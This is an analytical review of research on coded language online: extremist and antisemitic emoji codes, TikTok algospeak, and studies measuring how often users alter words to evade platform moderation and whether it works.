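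In February 2026, a local politician from the German far-right party AfD shared an Instagram video whose text asked whether "an Austrian painter" had been right that elites drink children's blood, with 🧃 attached to the word "elite". The painter can be read as Hitler, the juice box as Jews, and the blood-drinking as an antisemitic conspiracy theory. After a national outcry, the politician claimed not to have known that Hitler painted or what the emoji stood for. *Hate in Small Portions* (2026), an article by Wyn Brodersen and Maik Fielitz for the online extremism research network VOX-Pol, describes the episode but does not say whether the denial was true.

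The three references are less likely to be a coincidence than one would be, and a moderator can reasonably consider that. Someone who posts a single 🧃 under a video can deny hateful intent far more plausibly. The ADL warns readers not to treat the items on its list as hateful without a clear connection to extremism. Denial is much less plausible in the football abuse, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for posting a row of apes on a Black player's page after a missed penalty.

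### Extremist codes on TikTok and Instagram

Research on extremist emoji is mostly qualitative and is better at explaining what codes mean than at counting them. In *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (VOX-Pol, November 2025), Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe studied the comments under one TikTok video that the Daily Mail posted in January 2025. The video showed Elon Musk's speech at events for Donald Trump's inauguration, including a gesture that many viewers took for a Nazi salute. By 26 January it had 70 million views and 131,000 comments.

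The researchers collected comments by hand and sorted them into four groups: general praise for Musk, responses in other languages, "us versus them" comments and far-right coded language. The last group included several ordinary emoji. Black, white and red squares stood for the flags of Nazi Germany, and users posted the ninja to express hatred of Black people. They used the saluting face and the raised hand to show support for Musk's gesture. Some users explained how to use the codes correctly.

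The article does not give the number of comments the researchers read or the number that contained a code, so it can't show how common the codes were. The choice of video also matters, because a raised hand is an obvious response to a disputed salute. One commenter may have used it to express Nazi sympathy and another to mock the argument. The comments also reveal little about who wrote them, and some commenters may not have belonged to any far-right group.

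In a larger study, Brodersen and Fielitz used 34 hashtags, chosen from earlier research and preliminary searches, to collect 20,965 TikTok posts published between January 2025 and February 2026. All were in German or English and had more than 500 views. They coded a weighted random sample of 2,446 posts by hand. About 3% were unambiguously antisemitic. Another 19% were ambiguous, meaning that stereotypes, plays on sound, number codes or other indirect references allowed an antisemitic reading that the post did not state.

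Brodersen and Fielitz stress that these percentages do not estimate how common antisemitism is on TikTok, since a hashtag search finds only posts that users chose to tag. The percentages also do not measure emoji use alone, because the ambiguous category includes other kinds of allusion. The coding does show that trained researchers often remained unsure after examining a whole post. For every post they could call antisemitic, they found about six that they could not classify either way, and moderators have less time to spend on each post.

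They also report that ambiguous posts tended to get more views. The explicit posts had a median of about 1,800 views, and the middle half of them reached up to about 16,500, compared with more than 27,000 for the middle half of the ambiguous posts. The article presents this under the heading "Ambiguity Outperforms Explicitness", but the comparison does not establish a cause. Viewers may prefer jokes they have to work out. TikTok may also have restricted the explicit posts or removed the most popular ones before the researchers collected them, which would produce the same gap. Also, 3% of the sample is only about 70 posts.

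CyberWell's submission to the Oversight Board (Cohen Montemayor) covers antisemitic emoji and code words on Facebook and Instagram, in English and Arabic. CyberWell sent it in October 2025, when the Board was considering Brazilian and Irish posts with monkey emoji. The submission groups the codes into animals, devils, stand-ins for the word "Jews", and older stereotypes such as greed. Its evidence is selected posts, with no sample or counts, so words like "often" and "rarely" rest on CyberWell's own monitoring. CyberWell was also arguing for stricter enforcement, so it had reason to choose clear examples. The posts do show that the codes exist and how they work.

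At the other end of the political spectrum of extremism, Karo, Divon and Hallinan (2026), in *The TikTok Caliphate*, studied supporters of the jihadist organisations ISIS and Al-Qaeda. The researchers steered TikTok's recommendations so that the platform itself would show them terrorist propaganda, and then grouped the techniques they saw into five types:

- emoji codes, which also include other coded language and symbols;
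- audio camouflage, or altering recordings and the information attached to them;
- meme infiltration, or placing extremist material inside pop-culture references;
- blurred intent, or distorting sensitive images;
- bait-and-switch, or delaying the extremist message until later in the video.

The method shows that TikTok was still recommending such material despite its stated zero tolerance for violent extremism. It can't establish how much of the material exists or which technique works best, because the researchers saw only posts that had not been removed and that the algorithm recommended to their accounts. A post with an emoji code may have stayed up because of the emoji, because of altered audio or because nobody had checked it. These posts combine emoji with other elements, as TikTok memes generally do. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (Geboers and Bösch, 2025) describes TikTok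 memes as combinations of video, emoji and filters that sound brings to life.

### Do the codes exist mainly to evade moderation?

Most of these researchers present the codes at least partly as a way around moderation. *Memefication of antisemitism* (Salhi and Goldhorn, 2025) likewise analyses antisemitic TikTok posts as strategic concealment. The rival view is that people use codes mainly because sharing them is funny and shows they belong to a group. Brodersen and Fielitz take this view of "Agartha", a meme about a mythical Aryan civilisation inside a hollow earth and the most prominent hashtag in their data. They call irony the "engine" of the trend rather than a disguise for its ideology, and say the pleasure comes from inventing ever more absurd versions that outsiders can't understand.

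If people use a code to get past filters, they would probably avoid open extremism in the same place and have little use for the code where nobody is filtering. If the code marks group membership, it would probably appear next to openly extremist statements and in lightly moderated spaces, and members would be keen to teach it.

Much of the far-right and antisemitic material is better explained as a badge of group membership than as an attempt to evade moderation. Under the Musk video, some accounts had Hitler as their profile picture or swastikas in their usernames, and other comments included "Heil Hitler" in full. People who display their views this openly are hiding little, although a platform may check profiles and comments separately. Explaining a code in public also makes sense as recruitment but does very little for secrecy. The ADL found the fire extinguisher next to openly antisemitic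 content, and on Telegram as well as X. The ADL and CyberWell both report merchandise with the juice box on it, where there is no comment filter to evade. Although the ADL emphasises evasion, it acknowledges that some coded content is meant to reinforce antisemitism among people who already understand the references.

Other examples are hard to explain except as attempts to evade filters. Some commenters under the Musk video misspelled the Nazi greeting, which Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe attribute to fear of removal. The misspelling adds no humour that an outsider can see. One Arabic Facebook post in CyberWell's submission has a pig emoji in the middle of the word for "Jewish" and a rocket in the middle of the word for "missiles". The pig also works as an insult, but the rocket doesn't, so it is more likely that the writer was breaking up words that a filter might look for, though the rocket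 could be decoration. The jihadist techniques also suggest evasion. ISIS supporters face removal for content that far-right users can often pass off as a joke, and distorting an image or delaying the message is more obviously useful for avoiding moderation than for signalling membership.

The football abuse fits neither account well. The people who posted it wanted the player to understand it, so they were not speaking to an in-group, and others posted the N-word undisguised on the same pages. Many who used the monkey emoji probably chose it just as a quick and familiar insult. It got past Instagram's software anyway, so a post's survival is weak evidence of what the poster intended. Zhou and colleagues allow for this when they write that users exploit emoji "either deliberately or unintentionally".

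The jihadist codes can therefore fairly be described as mainly a way to evade moderation, but that description is doubtful for the antisemitic memes and poor for the abuse after the final. The motives are also hard to separate because a code that outsiders can't read will often get past a filter too. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* notes that dogwhistles keep changing so that the out-group does not notice them. A group's joke may also last longer than others because moderators were slow to learn it. All these motives are inferred from posts. None of these studies is based on asking users why they chose an emoji, or on comparing what the same users write on strictly and loosely moderated platforms.

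## Who uses substitutions, and why?

Researchers have asked creators who fear wrongful removal why they alter their words. Klug and colleagues got the most detailed answers, from interviews with 19 TikTok creators in June and July 2022.

### What 19 creators said

The researchers listed 70 well-known examples of algospeak from news stories and from posts on Twitter, Reddit and TikTok. They searched TikTok for each one and kept only videos that used it in its coded sense, such as "swimmers" for vaccinated people. They left out videos with graphic nudity, violence or extremism. They then messaged 198 creators through Instagram, since TikTok doesn't allow direct messages between accounts that don't follow each other, and 19 agreed to an interview.

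Fifteen of the 19 interviewees lived in the United States, two in Britain and two in Canada. They were between 19 and 32 years old, 16 were white, and they had from 14,000 to 554,100 followers. Their content included sex education, LGBTQ+ life, books, comedy and product promotion. Because all of them had already used algospeak, the interviews can't show how many TikTok users disguise words. They also can't show why abusive users do it, because the search for participants left out extremists.

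Most participants had received at least one notice that a video broke TikTok's rules, such as those on harassment, dangerous acts or nudity. TikTok had removed videos, temporarily stopped some participants from uploading, and banned three temporarily or permanently. Klug and colleagues describe all the affected content as benign, but they don't report checking this against TikTok's records, so the judgement depends heavily on what the participants told them.

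Five participants also believed that TikTok had shadowbanned them, or hidden their videos from other users without notice. Three others doubted that TikTok does this and thought some creators were blaming shadowbans for ordinary low view counts. One of the three called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language" but credited it with keeping many videos online. The two opinions are compatible, because someone can fear removal without believing in shadowbans.

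Participants worked out what to avoid by posting and seeing what happened, reading the community guidelines and watching other creators. Sixteen concluded that TikTok searches on-screen text, captions and hashtags for keywords, so they mostly disguised written words. Seven suspected that it scans speech too. One of the seven, a sex educator, told viewers to "use these rubber bands on your eggplant" instead of mentioning condoms, which a viewer who needs basic advice may not understand.

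Most participants began by changing a single word. When they thought the software had learned a replacement, they invented another or turned to emoji and gestures. They also tried to keep their videos easy for the intended audience to find and understand. Five said viewers found the results funny, but for six, the benefits didn't make up for feeling forced to use substitutions.

Their complaints about moderation fell into four groups:

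| Complaint | Participants who made it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Software ignores context | 9 | TikTok removed an educational video about sexual assault as harassment after its creator wrote the word "harassment" |
| Decisions look random | 12 | TikTok removed a joke about flicking the Bean, a sculpture in Chicago |
| Worse videos stay up | 16 | A sex educator lost a diagram of the vulva but kept seeing hate speech and explicit videos |
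| Moderation is biased against marginalised groups | 9 | A creator blamed the word "lesbian" for a video that TikTok had removed or hidden |

Creators can see a removal notice, so their reports of removals are probably accurate. Their comparisons with other creators are less reliable. Viewers notice the bad videos that TikTok's software missed, but they never see most of the ones it caught, because it usually removes them before anyone watches. A single creator also can't tell whether TikTok removes one group's harmless videos more often than another's.

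### Different aims, the same technique

Calhoun and Fawcett give a similar account of why TikTok creators alter words. They compare the altered words to an avoidance register, a set of expressions that speakers use when the ordinary ones are off limits. Creators most often disguised words about race, gender and sexuality, in response to moderation that the researchers believe falls disproportionately on marginalised users. Calhoun told Yates that people of all backgrounds altered their wording, but that those who expressed the most fear of suppression came mainly from marginalised groups. She also said that there are no public statistics on TikTok's moderation, so it is much harder for outsiders to document whether moderation is disproportionate than to document creators' fear of it.

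According to Hughes and colleagues, people who want to describe their own experience of racism worry that moderators will mistake terms such as "racism" or "white supremacy" for hateful language.

Other creators want to protect their reach or income. Hughes and colleagues note that losing advertising money or views can threaten a creator's livelihood, and that an account may struggle to recover even if the platform made a mistake. The researchers found three of their 19 interviewees through their use of "blink in lio" for "link in bio", a phrase that directs viewers to links on a creator's profile. All three made videos about promotion or coaching, which are not taboo subjects. The comedian Alex Pearlman gives a likely reason in BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025). He rarely says "YouTube" on TikTok because he believes that videos sending people to a competitor do badly,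 though TikTok denies this.

News organisations also use substitutions. Erika Marzano of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle says her team uses symbols, numbers and asterisks on TikTok but avoids euphemisms, which can be specific to one language or group.

Opponents of COVID-19 vaccines who used substitutions were often trying to avoid platform rules aimed at posts like theirs. *People are using coded language to avoid social media moderation* (Steinberg, 2021), an article for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, gives examples such as "vachscene" for "vaccine", a unicorn emoji with the same meaning, and the V-shaped zodiac sign ♈ at the start of "vax". The penalty these users feared could be as mild as a label. One Instagram user wrote that a "horrific misspelling" was a test of whether Instagram would attach its COVID-19 sticker. The post still had no sticker eight days later, but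 the user had no correctly spelled copy to compare it with.

Rachel Moran, a misinformation researcher at the University of Washington, told Steinberg that the codes also created a sense of community. People who understood the unicorn might trust a claim more because it came from someone in their group. Some took pride in losing an account, and their followers quickly moved to the replacement. But Moran thought cryptic codes might also limit how far misinformation spread.

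Hughes and colleagues note that racists can also use the emoji and respellings that Black users adopted to discuss racism, but may see no need to on platforms that tolerate racial harassment.

One interviewee, a queer creator, used an anti-gay slur in a reclaimed sense, and TikTok removed the posts as hate speech. The creator then replaced most of the slur with an emoji whose name sounds like it. Someone using the slur as an insult could type the same characters. Similarly, "c0vid" could come from a vaccine opponent or from a nurse who has heard that TikTok hides videos about the disease. At most, a moderator can infer from the spelling that the writer expected a filter, and has to read the rest of the post to find out why the writer wanted to avoid it. A platform that treated disguised words as proof of bad intent would also penalise people who adopted them only after it had wrongly removed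 their posts.

### How a belief about moderation spreads

Suppose a creator's video about depression gets a tenth of her usual views. TikTok doesn't tell her why, and the video may have been dull or badly timed. She blames the word "depression", spells it with a zero in her next video, and her views return to normal. That would probably have happened anyway, since an ordinary result usually follows an unusually bad one. Her viewers notice the new spelling, assume she had a reason for it, and copy it, though nobody has tested whether the word made any difference.

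Real creators describe similar reasoning. Some of the 19 interviewees took up algospeak because they had seen it on TikTok. One believed that TikTok had hidden a video about LGBTQ+ issues ten times because it contained the words "gay" and "trans", then shown it to other users on the eleventh attempt. If nearly identical uploads can get such different results, a creator who changes a word and tries again may succeed by chance. The participant who disguised the word "harassment" came closest to testing the tactic, because the altered video stayed up, but that was only one comparison.

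Failure doesn't necessarily weaken the belief that disguises work. Many participants thought TikTok gradually learned what their codes meant. They could credit the disguise when a post did well and conclude that TikTok had learned the code when it did badly.

There is no published list of penalised words. Hughes and colleagues say that creators therefore avoid both obvious risks such as swearing and neighbouring subjects such as mental health, "just in case". Zhao's *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* reflects this uncertainty by defining algospeak as people's attempt to bypass moderation "as they perceive it". Sarah T. Roberts, who studies the internet at the University of California, Los Angeles, told BBC News that people invent "all sorts of folk theories" when they can't see the rules.

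In August 2025, during protests against immigration raids in the United States, thousands of users posted about a nonexistent "music festival" in Los Angeles. Many believed platforms were hiding news of the protests and used the phrase as a code. The linguist Adam Aleksic, quoted by BBC News, found no evidence that platforms had suppressed the protests. In his account, people engaged with the coded videos because they enjoyed being in on the joke, which made these videos more popular than ordinary ones about the same events. Users then took the difference as proof of censorship. Ariana Jasmine Afshar, an activist creator who posted one of the videos, said she had "no clue" whether the code had helped.

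### Do platforms secretly reduce reach?

The usual belief is that platforms hide posts without telling their authors and that particular words cause this. The first claim has much better evidence than the second.

BBC News lists several cases in which platforms restricted or promoted content. Documents leaked in 2019 showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress videos by users who were "ugly", poor, disabled or LGBTQ+. TikTok called this a blunt measure against bullying and said it had ended. Investigations by the BBC and Human Rights Watch found that Facebook and Instagram restricted Palestinian users and pro-Palestinian content in the weeks after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. Meta admitted mistakes but denied deliberately suppressing anyone. TikTok also admitted in 2023 that it had a "heating" button for making chosen videos popular. Pearlman reasons that it must also have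 a button for making videos less popular, which is a guess, but a reasonable one given the leaked instructions.

TikTok, Meta and YouTube say that they remove or suppress posts only for breaking published rules and that they always notify the user. The leaked instructions suggest that this was not true of TikTok in the past, but they don't show what TikTok does now.

The companies also deny penalising particular words. YouTube told BBC News that it has no list of banned or restricted words, and Meta and TikTok called the idea a myth. Yet TikTok's report to California describes keyword lists. When the researchers searched TikTok for their 70 examples in 2022, three returned no videos, only a reminder of TikTok's guidelines or a crisis helpline, so the search function clearly recognised some coded terms. But blocking a search is different from quietly showing a permitted video to fewer people,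 and a keyword match might only trigger a closer check.

The BBC's article objects to the belief on the sensible ground that TikTok would surely have suppressed "unalive" by now if it wanted to limit videos about murder. This is a good reason to doubt that TikTok is deliberately hiding the subject, but a weaker reason to doubt that it has a crude filter nobody has updated. Such a filter would be enough to justify some creators' fears.

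*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) tested for hidden penalties more systematically by comparing the reach of videos on opposing sides of three contested political topics. It found no evidence that TikTok moderately or strongly suppressed either side. Videos from the side it calls oppositional drew more reactions per view, which the paper suggests may help explain why people perceive suppression. The study did not rule out all differences in distribution, and its comparison could not detect a penalty that affected both sides equally, such as one for a word that both use.

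Creators therefore have good reason to think that platforms have sometimes reduced reach without disclosing it, but much less reason to blame a particular word when one of their own videos does badly.

### After TikTok's US operations changed hands

On 22 January 2026, TikTok announced that its American business was being transferred to a joint venture with mostly US investors, including Oracle, the technology company of Larry Ellison, an ally of President Trump. Within days, users accused the new owners of suppressing videos about raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026) reports that California's governor and lawmakers in the European Union called for investigations.

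TikTok blamed the faults on a power outage at a data centre. According to the Associated Press' *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026), they included view counts that temporarily showed zero on videos people had watched. In 2022, one of the 19 interviewees had described zero views as a sign of a shadowban, so users understandably read the fault as censorship. Reason (2026) found that creators posting about HIV or being ill had also reported zero views. Pretti died the day before the outage, so many people were trying to post about the shooting while TikTok was failing.

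Benjamin Guinaudeau and seven other researchers tested the claims in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, using data on more than 100,000 videos. They compared political keywords with harmless ones such as "recipe" and "oscar".

| What users believed | What the researchers could examine | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok was blocking posts about ICE, Pretti or Epstein | Public posts containing those words | Posts on all topics fell almost to zero on 25 January; mentions of ICE and Pretti recovered about a day later |
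| TikTok was hiding political videos | Total views by keyword | Views of political and non-political videos fell together, then began to recover |
| For You feeds contained less politics | No individual users' feeds | Not tested directly |
| TikTok was blocking "Epstein" in private messages | No private messages | Not tested |

The results make large-scale political suppression in those days unlikely, but the researchers say TikTok could have hidden a few posts, or only those critical of Trump, without visibly changing the totals. TikTok says it has not altered its algorithm under the new owners. Guinaudeau told Michigan Public that outsiders can't verify such statements.

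Complaints continued after the outage. Ryan Broderick, who edits a newsletter about internet culture, told Talking Points Memo that TikTok had removed several of its videos without explanation since the takeover, and that some creators were giving up on the platform. But similar complaints came before the sale. Pearlman says that TikTok removed several of his Epstein videos on one day in August 2025, after which he began calling Epstein "the Island Man". Digiday's *TikTok moderation has pushed some news creators to the limit* reports that Dylan Page, a news creator with 18.2 million followers, announced a break from TikTok on 5 January, citing censorship and falling views. Unexplained removals alone therefore don't show that the new owners changed anything.

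Some users had long expected interference. *How TikTok Creators Anticipated and Addressed the US Takeover of the Platform* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk by Carlos Entrena-Serrano and Tom Wright, who set up two new accounts and studied the videos about the takeover that TikTok showed them. These included claims that TikTok had altered its recommendations, especially after its brief US ban in January 2025.

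The evidence that people censored themselves more after the sale is mostly personal testimony. A student columnist for The DePaulia, a Chicago university newspaper, writes that many users now watch their words more carefully, and describes a video about immigration that got only a few likes, "seemingly" because TikTok had not promoted it. Creators were making the same inference years earlier, taking weak results as a sign of a hidden penalty. In the keyword counts, plain mentions of ICE and Pretti returned within about a day, which is slight evidence against a sudden mass move to coded language. The counts don't measure how many other people switched to a code or decided not to post.

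### Habit, fashion and everyday speech

Many people who write "unalive" are probably not thinking about a filter. Calhoun and Fawcett found that self-censorship had spread on TikTok to posts at little risk of removal, because users constantly imitate and adapt each other's jokes. In such posts, writers can alter a word to show off their creativity, comment on society or signal a political position. "Isnotreal" for "Israel", an example that Calhoun gave Yates, disguises the name but also expresses the writer's opinion of the country.

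People also use substitutions on other platforms out of habit. Hughes and colleagues describe people putting asterisks in harmless words and censoring themselves on sites such as Tumblr that, they say, do not monitor text. They also say that marginalised users invent most of the forms and other people adopt them once they become fashionable, as often happens with new slang.

Some of these words have passed into speech. People now use "unalive" in some offline settings, according to a Scientific American article about Aleksic's book *Algospeak*. In *We are going to kill “unalive”*, the technology writer Anil Dash (2026) reports that people born in the 20th century usually don't know the word unless they have children or study internet culture, while younger people find it ordinary. Dash also suspects that the penalty users are trying to avoid may exist only in their minds, because nobody is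 willing to risk using the plain word to find out.

These are observations rather than measurements, and people differ in how deliberately they use substitutions. The DePaulia's columnist admits to using algospeak in conversation without noticing. Stephen Goodwin, a computer science student quoted in the same article, has never had a post removed but still alters words online, which he calls "a conscious choice".

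## How common are substitutions, and do they work?

Researchers have counted substitutions in a few communities, but they can count only the ones that they or their software recognise. A program that looks for Latin letters in Chinese text will miss an emoji, and a reader who doesn't know a code will overlook it. It is even harder to measure how often substitutions succeed. The company, at least, has a record of the posts it removes, but it has no record of disguised posts that get past its software. From outside, those posts look the same as posts that the software checked and correctly left alone.

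Missing posts can distort the measured share of disguised posts in either direction. The share can look too large if mostly undisguised posts were removed before the count, as may have happened with the racist tweets sent to footballers. It will look too small if the researchers' software overlooks disguised posts. Counts also miss people who avoid a subject altogether.

### Altered captions in Chinese film recaps

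Zhao made the most detailed count, using Chinese videos that retell the plots of films. The creators narrate over clips and print the narration on the screen, so they can say a word normally and disguise it only in the caption. Zhao searched YouTube for the Chinese term for these recaps, chose 96 channels with at least 1,000 videos each, and downloaded 200,913 recaps posted before 2025. Of these channels, 73 also had accounts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, usually with many more followers than on YouTube. The creators therefore probably wrote their captions for Douyin and reposted the videos on YouTube.

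Zhao chose film recaps partly because they contain a lot of text, violence and sex, and expected fewer alterations in pet videos or comedy clips. The results therefore don't represent Chinese videos in general.

Software read the captions from the video frames. A version of the language model GPT-4o then suggested words in which Latin letters had replaced Chinese characters, as in 精L for 精灵 (*jingling*, "elf"). Zhao checked the suggestions by hand and compiled a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. The count covers only this kind of substitution, not emoji, split or omitted words, or euphemisms such as "Uncle Hat" for the police. Zhao also discarded doubtful cases, and calls the result a lower bound.

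How common the practice looks depends heavily on the unit. The last row of this table adds up Zhao's counts for all topics.

| What is counted | Share with an alteration |
|---|---|
| Channels | About 80% |
| Videos | About 15% |
| Individual uses of the dictionary's words | About 2.7% (89,765 of 3.3 million) |

The share of videos with an alteration is slightly uncertain. Zhao reports that 157,343 videos had none, so the share would be nearly 22% if all the others had one. A share of 15% would mean that the total was only about 185,000 videos, perhaps because the software couldn't extract usable captions from the rest. Either way, most videos had no alteration of this kind.

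The alterations were also concentrated. In 9.3% of videos, creators altered more than a tenth of the dictionary words that came up. These videos made up well over half of those with any alteration, although some may have contained few dictionary words.

Violent subjects had the highest rates:

| Topic | Altered uses | Unaltered uses | Share altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 356,856 | 5.51% |
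| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 105,741 | 4.25% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 167,343 | 3.47% |
| Death | 18,097 | 542,289 | 3.23% |
| Police | 8,391 | 255,548 | 3.18% |
| Sex | 1,586 | 58,269 | 2.65% |
| "Most", "first" and similar words | 10,082 | 554,101 | 1.79% |
| Money | 2,677 | 240,813 | 1.10% |

(Another table in the paper has different overall rates, including 2.9% for killing, but without counts to check them against.)

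Even words about killing appeared in their ordinary form about 19 times out of 20. Most creators presumably did not believe that one plain mention would make a video fail, or they would have altered these words far more often. Channels varied widely, though, and about 30% altered more than a tenth of the dictionary words they used.

Creators of film recaps disguise even the words "most" and "first", apparently because of China's advertising law. The law bans absolute claims such as "the best", and platforms enforce the ban against sellers. Most film recaps aren't advertisements, so creators seem to have applied the rule well beyond its purpose. Douyin says the rule doesn't apply to ordinary users.

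To find out what creators might be worried about, Zhao restored the original words in a 5% sample of the captions and ran it through two commercial tools that creators use to check their text before posting. Creators had altered 171 words in the sample, and the tools flagged only 61 of them. The tools also flagged unaltered words more than 4,000 times. Creators and the companies behind these tools evidently disagree about which words are risky, and neither group has access to Douyin's own records.

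The dictionary contains very few political terms. Zhao suspects that creators avoid politics completely because they expect severe censorship. A low rate of alteration can therefore mean that creators consider a subject either safe or too dangerous to mention even in disguise.

Zhao expected creators with money at stake to be more careful. To test this, Zhao identified 498 videos, from 26 channels, in which the creator had inserted a paid advertisement into the narration. The alteration rate was 1.26 percentage points lower in videos with an advertisement, after allowing for caption length and differences between channels. For the 189 terms that creators altered most often, it was 3.11 points lower. (Zhao calls the second difference an increase in the text, but the regression table has a minus sign.) A channel's followers and likes on Douyin had no clear relationship with alteration, and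 channels didn't measurably change their habits after their first advertisement.

The difference varied by topic. Compared with other videos from the same channels on the same day, videos with advertisements had more altered superlatives (3.02% against 2.21%) but fewer altered words about the police (1.33% against 3.33%). Creators may have followed the advertising law more closely when they were advertising. Zhao has no firm explanation for the drop in other alterations. Sponsors may prefer readable captions, but there is no test of this in the data.

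None of these figures show whether the alterations helped videos evade moderation, because Zhao had only the copies that survived on YouTube and no record of which videos Douyin had removed or shown to fewer people.

### Disguised insults in game communities

*Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied abuse among players of otome games, romance games made mainly for women. The researchers collected 620,045 posts from Reddit and from Weibo, a Chinese social network, including some from general gaming communities for comparison. Language models labelled each post as toxic or not and gave a short reason. The researchers then kept the words that appeared in both the reason and the post, and found 4,013 different toxic expressions on Weibo and 606 on Reddit.

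They sorted these expressions, which they call toxic spans, by how the writer had varied the wording:

| Kind of variation | Weibo | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Slang and memes | 26.49% | 16.17% |
| Abbreviations | 6.58% | 5.11% |
| Similar-sounding or similar-looking substitutes | 5.03% | 0.33% |
| Emoji | 1.79% | 1.16% |
| Any of these | 39.89% | 22.77% |

Most of the nearly 40% on Weibo is slang, which isn't necessarily a disguise. Fans may use a rude nickname for a game company because it is funny, or because everyone else does. Substitutes and emoji together account for less than 7% of the Weibo expressions and about 1.5% (about nine expressions) of those on Reddit. The Reddit figure may be too low because the researchers extracted only strings of two or more letters from English posts, which would normally discard emoji and break up words containing digits.

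These are shares of distinct expressions, so an insult counts once however often people used it. The share of posts is much higher, with 16,700 of the 24,311 toxic Weibo posts (69%) containing some kind of variation, again including slang.

Missing posts could make these percentages too low or too high. In a test against human labels, the model found 80% of the toxic Weibo posts, and those it missed often contained homophones or abbreviated swearing. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their percentages as lower bounds. But they also excluded deleted posts, and if Weibo deletes plain insults more readily than disguised ones, the share of disguised insults among all those posted could be lower than the study's figure.

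The toxic Weibo posts with variation received a mean of 26.76 comments and 24.64 reposts, compared with 8.37 and 10.98 for those without. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Weibo makes toxic posts less visible and that varied wording may get around this. That may be so, but the comparison doesn't account for who wrote the posts, how long they were, or when they appeared. People who know a community's slang are probably established fans, who tend to have more followers. A long post has more room both for a slang word and for an argument that people want to answer. After a rapper mocked otome players in August 2024, the toxic share of posts in the general otome community rose from the usual 22% to 37% within 72 hours, and posts from such a week could easily contain more insider insults and attract more replies. A few very popular posts can also raise a mean considerably.

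A fairer comparison would set a person's varied posts against the same person's plain ones. Researchers have done this with older data from Instagram.

### Instagram's restricted tags

In 2012 Instagram restricted hashtags that promoted eating disorders, and users began to respell them. In *Thyghgapp*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied posts from January 2011 to November 2014 and identified 17 tags that Instagram had blocked or put behind a warning, along with 672 respelled versions of them. Posts with a respelled tag received more likes and comments. According to Georgia Tech's summary of the research, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), content under the respelled tags also mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than content from the wider community of people with eating disorders.

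The summary's full title includes the claim that banning words "makes it worse". The study clearly shows that the restriction didn't stop people from posting. It is weaker evidence that the restriction made the content more harmful, because the people who respelled tags may have been the most committed, or the most unwell, from the start. The study also can't show how many people stopped posting, or never found the community, because the usual tags no longer worked.

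Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, reanalyzed the same data and compared it with Twitter, which hadn't restricted the tags. Of 2.4 million Instagram posts with a restricted tag or a variant, 51.9% had at least one variant, compared with 15.0% in a sample of 4,043 tweets. On Instagram, the share rose by 13.1 percentage points after the restriction, while the change on Twitter was small and not statistically significant. Although the Twitter sample covers only about three months before the restriction, the comparison makes it likely that Instagram's action, rather than a fashion spreading across social media, caused most of the growth.

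The spellings also moved further from the originals. Stewart and colleagues measured this by edit distance, the fewest letters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one spelling into another. "Cofee" is one edit from "coffee", and "kawfee" is three. Newcomers used the most distant spellings, and members tended to return to ordinary ones the longer they stayed. The researchers suggest that newcomers may have wanted to prove that they belonged, or to claim a tag of their own. Some may also have been banned users who had opened new accounts, in which case extreme spellings would partly reflect earlier failures to avoid moderation.

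The follow-up also compared posts by the same member, adjusting for the number of tags and the member's time in the community. Posts with variants then no longer received more comments, and they received only about 1% more likes for each edit. The gap on Weibo might remain after the same adjustment, since it involves different people and a different kind of post, but the Instagram result shows that an unadjusted difference can be misleading.

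Counts of respelled tags may also be getting less useful. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024), a study of eating-disorder content on TikTok, counted tags it classed as evading moderation. The most common appeared 138 times, half of them alongside a tag about recovery, so people trying to get better may be respelling words too. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes users communicating through images and sounds alongside text or instead of it. If people move from respelled tags to pictures, a study of tags would find fewer of them even if the amount of harmful content stayed the same.

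### Undetected, still online or widely seen

When people say that a substitution "works", they can mean three different things.

| Outcome | What researchers would need to measure it |
|---|---|
| The software doesn't detect the post | The platform's records, or a direct test of its filter |
| The platform doesn't remove the post | Repeated checks on posts from the moment they appear |
| Many people see the post | View counts for the post and for a comparable plain version |

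A post can achieve one of these without the others, because software, reviewers and search restrictions act separately. *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports that TikTok blocked searches for one plainly spelled tag and sent users to mental health resources instead, yet the researchers' data contained 31 uses of that tag. Some of these may date from before the block.

If undisguised posts often survive moderation, a disguised post's survival is weak evidence that the disguise worked. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) describes a test of AutoMod, the automatic filter on the live-streaming platform Twitch, in which bots sent messages in a closed environment. Even at its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged only 22% of the hateful messages. A disguised insult that appears in a Twitch chat might therefore have appeared without the disguise. Similarly, Geboers and Bösch found that few of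 the far-right videos they tracked on TikTok disappeared, even when the hate was explicit in the sound or text. They think this may be because TikTok relies on users to report such videos.

Roblox's chat filter replaces blocked text with # symbols, which gives researchers an unusual chance to see what a filter blocks. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and colleagues recorded about two million chat messages and found that the filter had masked all or part of 4% of them. They then read the messages of 94 users whose text had been masked repeatedly. These users kept sending altered messages, and some got through. The researchers aimed to describe what users did and didn't calculate how often it worked. Because they chose people who kept trying, they also couldn't tell how many users gave up after the first masked message.

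Experiments with language models, such as the one by Fillies and colleagues, can't show how often disguises succeed on a platform, because no platform decides whether to remove the messages and no audience sees them. Fillies and colleagues also acknowledge that their disguised messages may differ from what real users write.

The coded videos about a "music festival" in Los Angeles suggest that how widely a post spreads depends on viewers as well as filters. BBC News points out that people's beliefs about algorithms, even wrong ones, change their behaviour, which shapes what the algorithms do.

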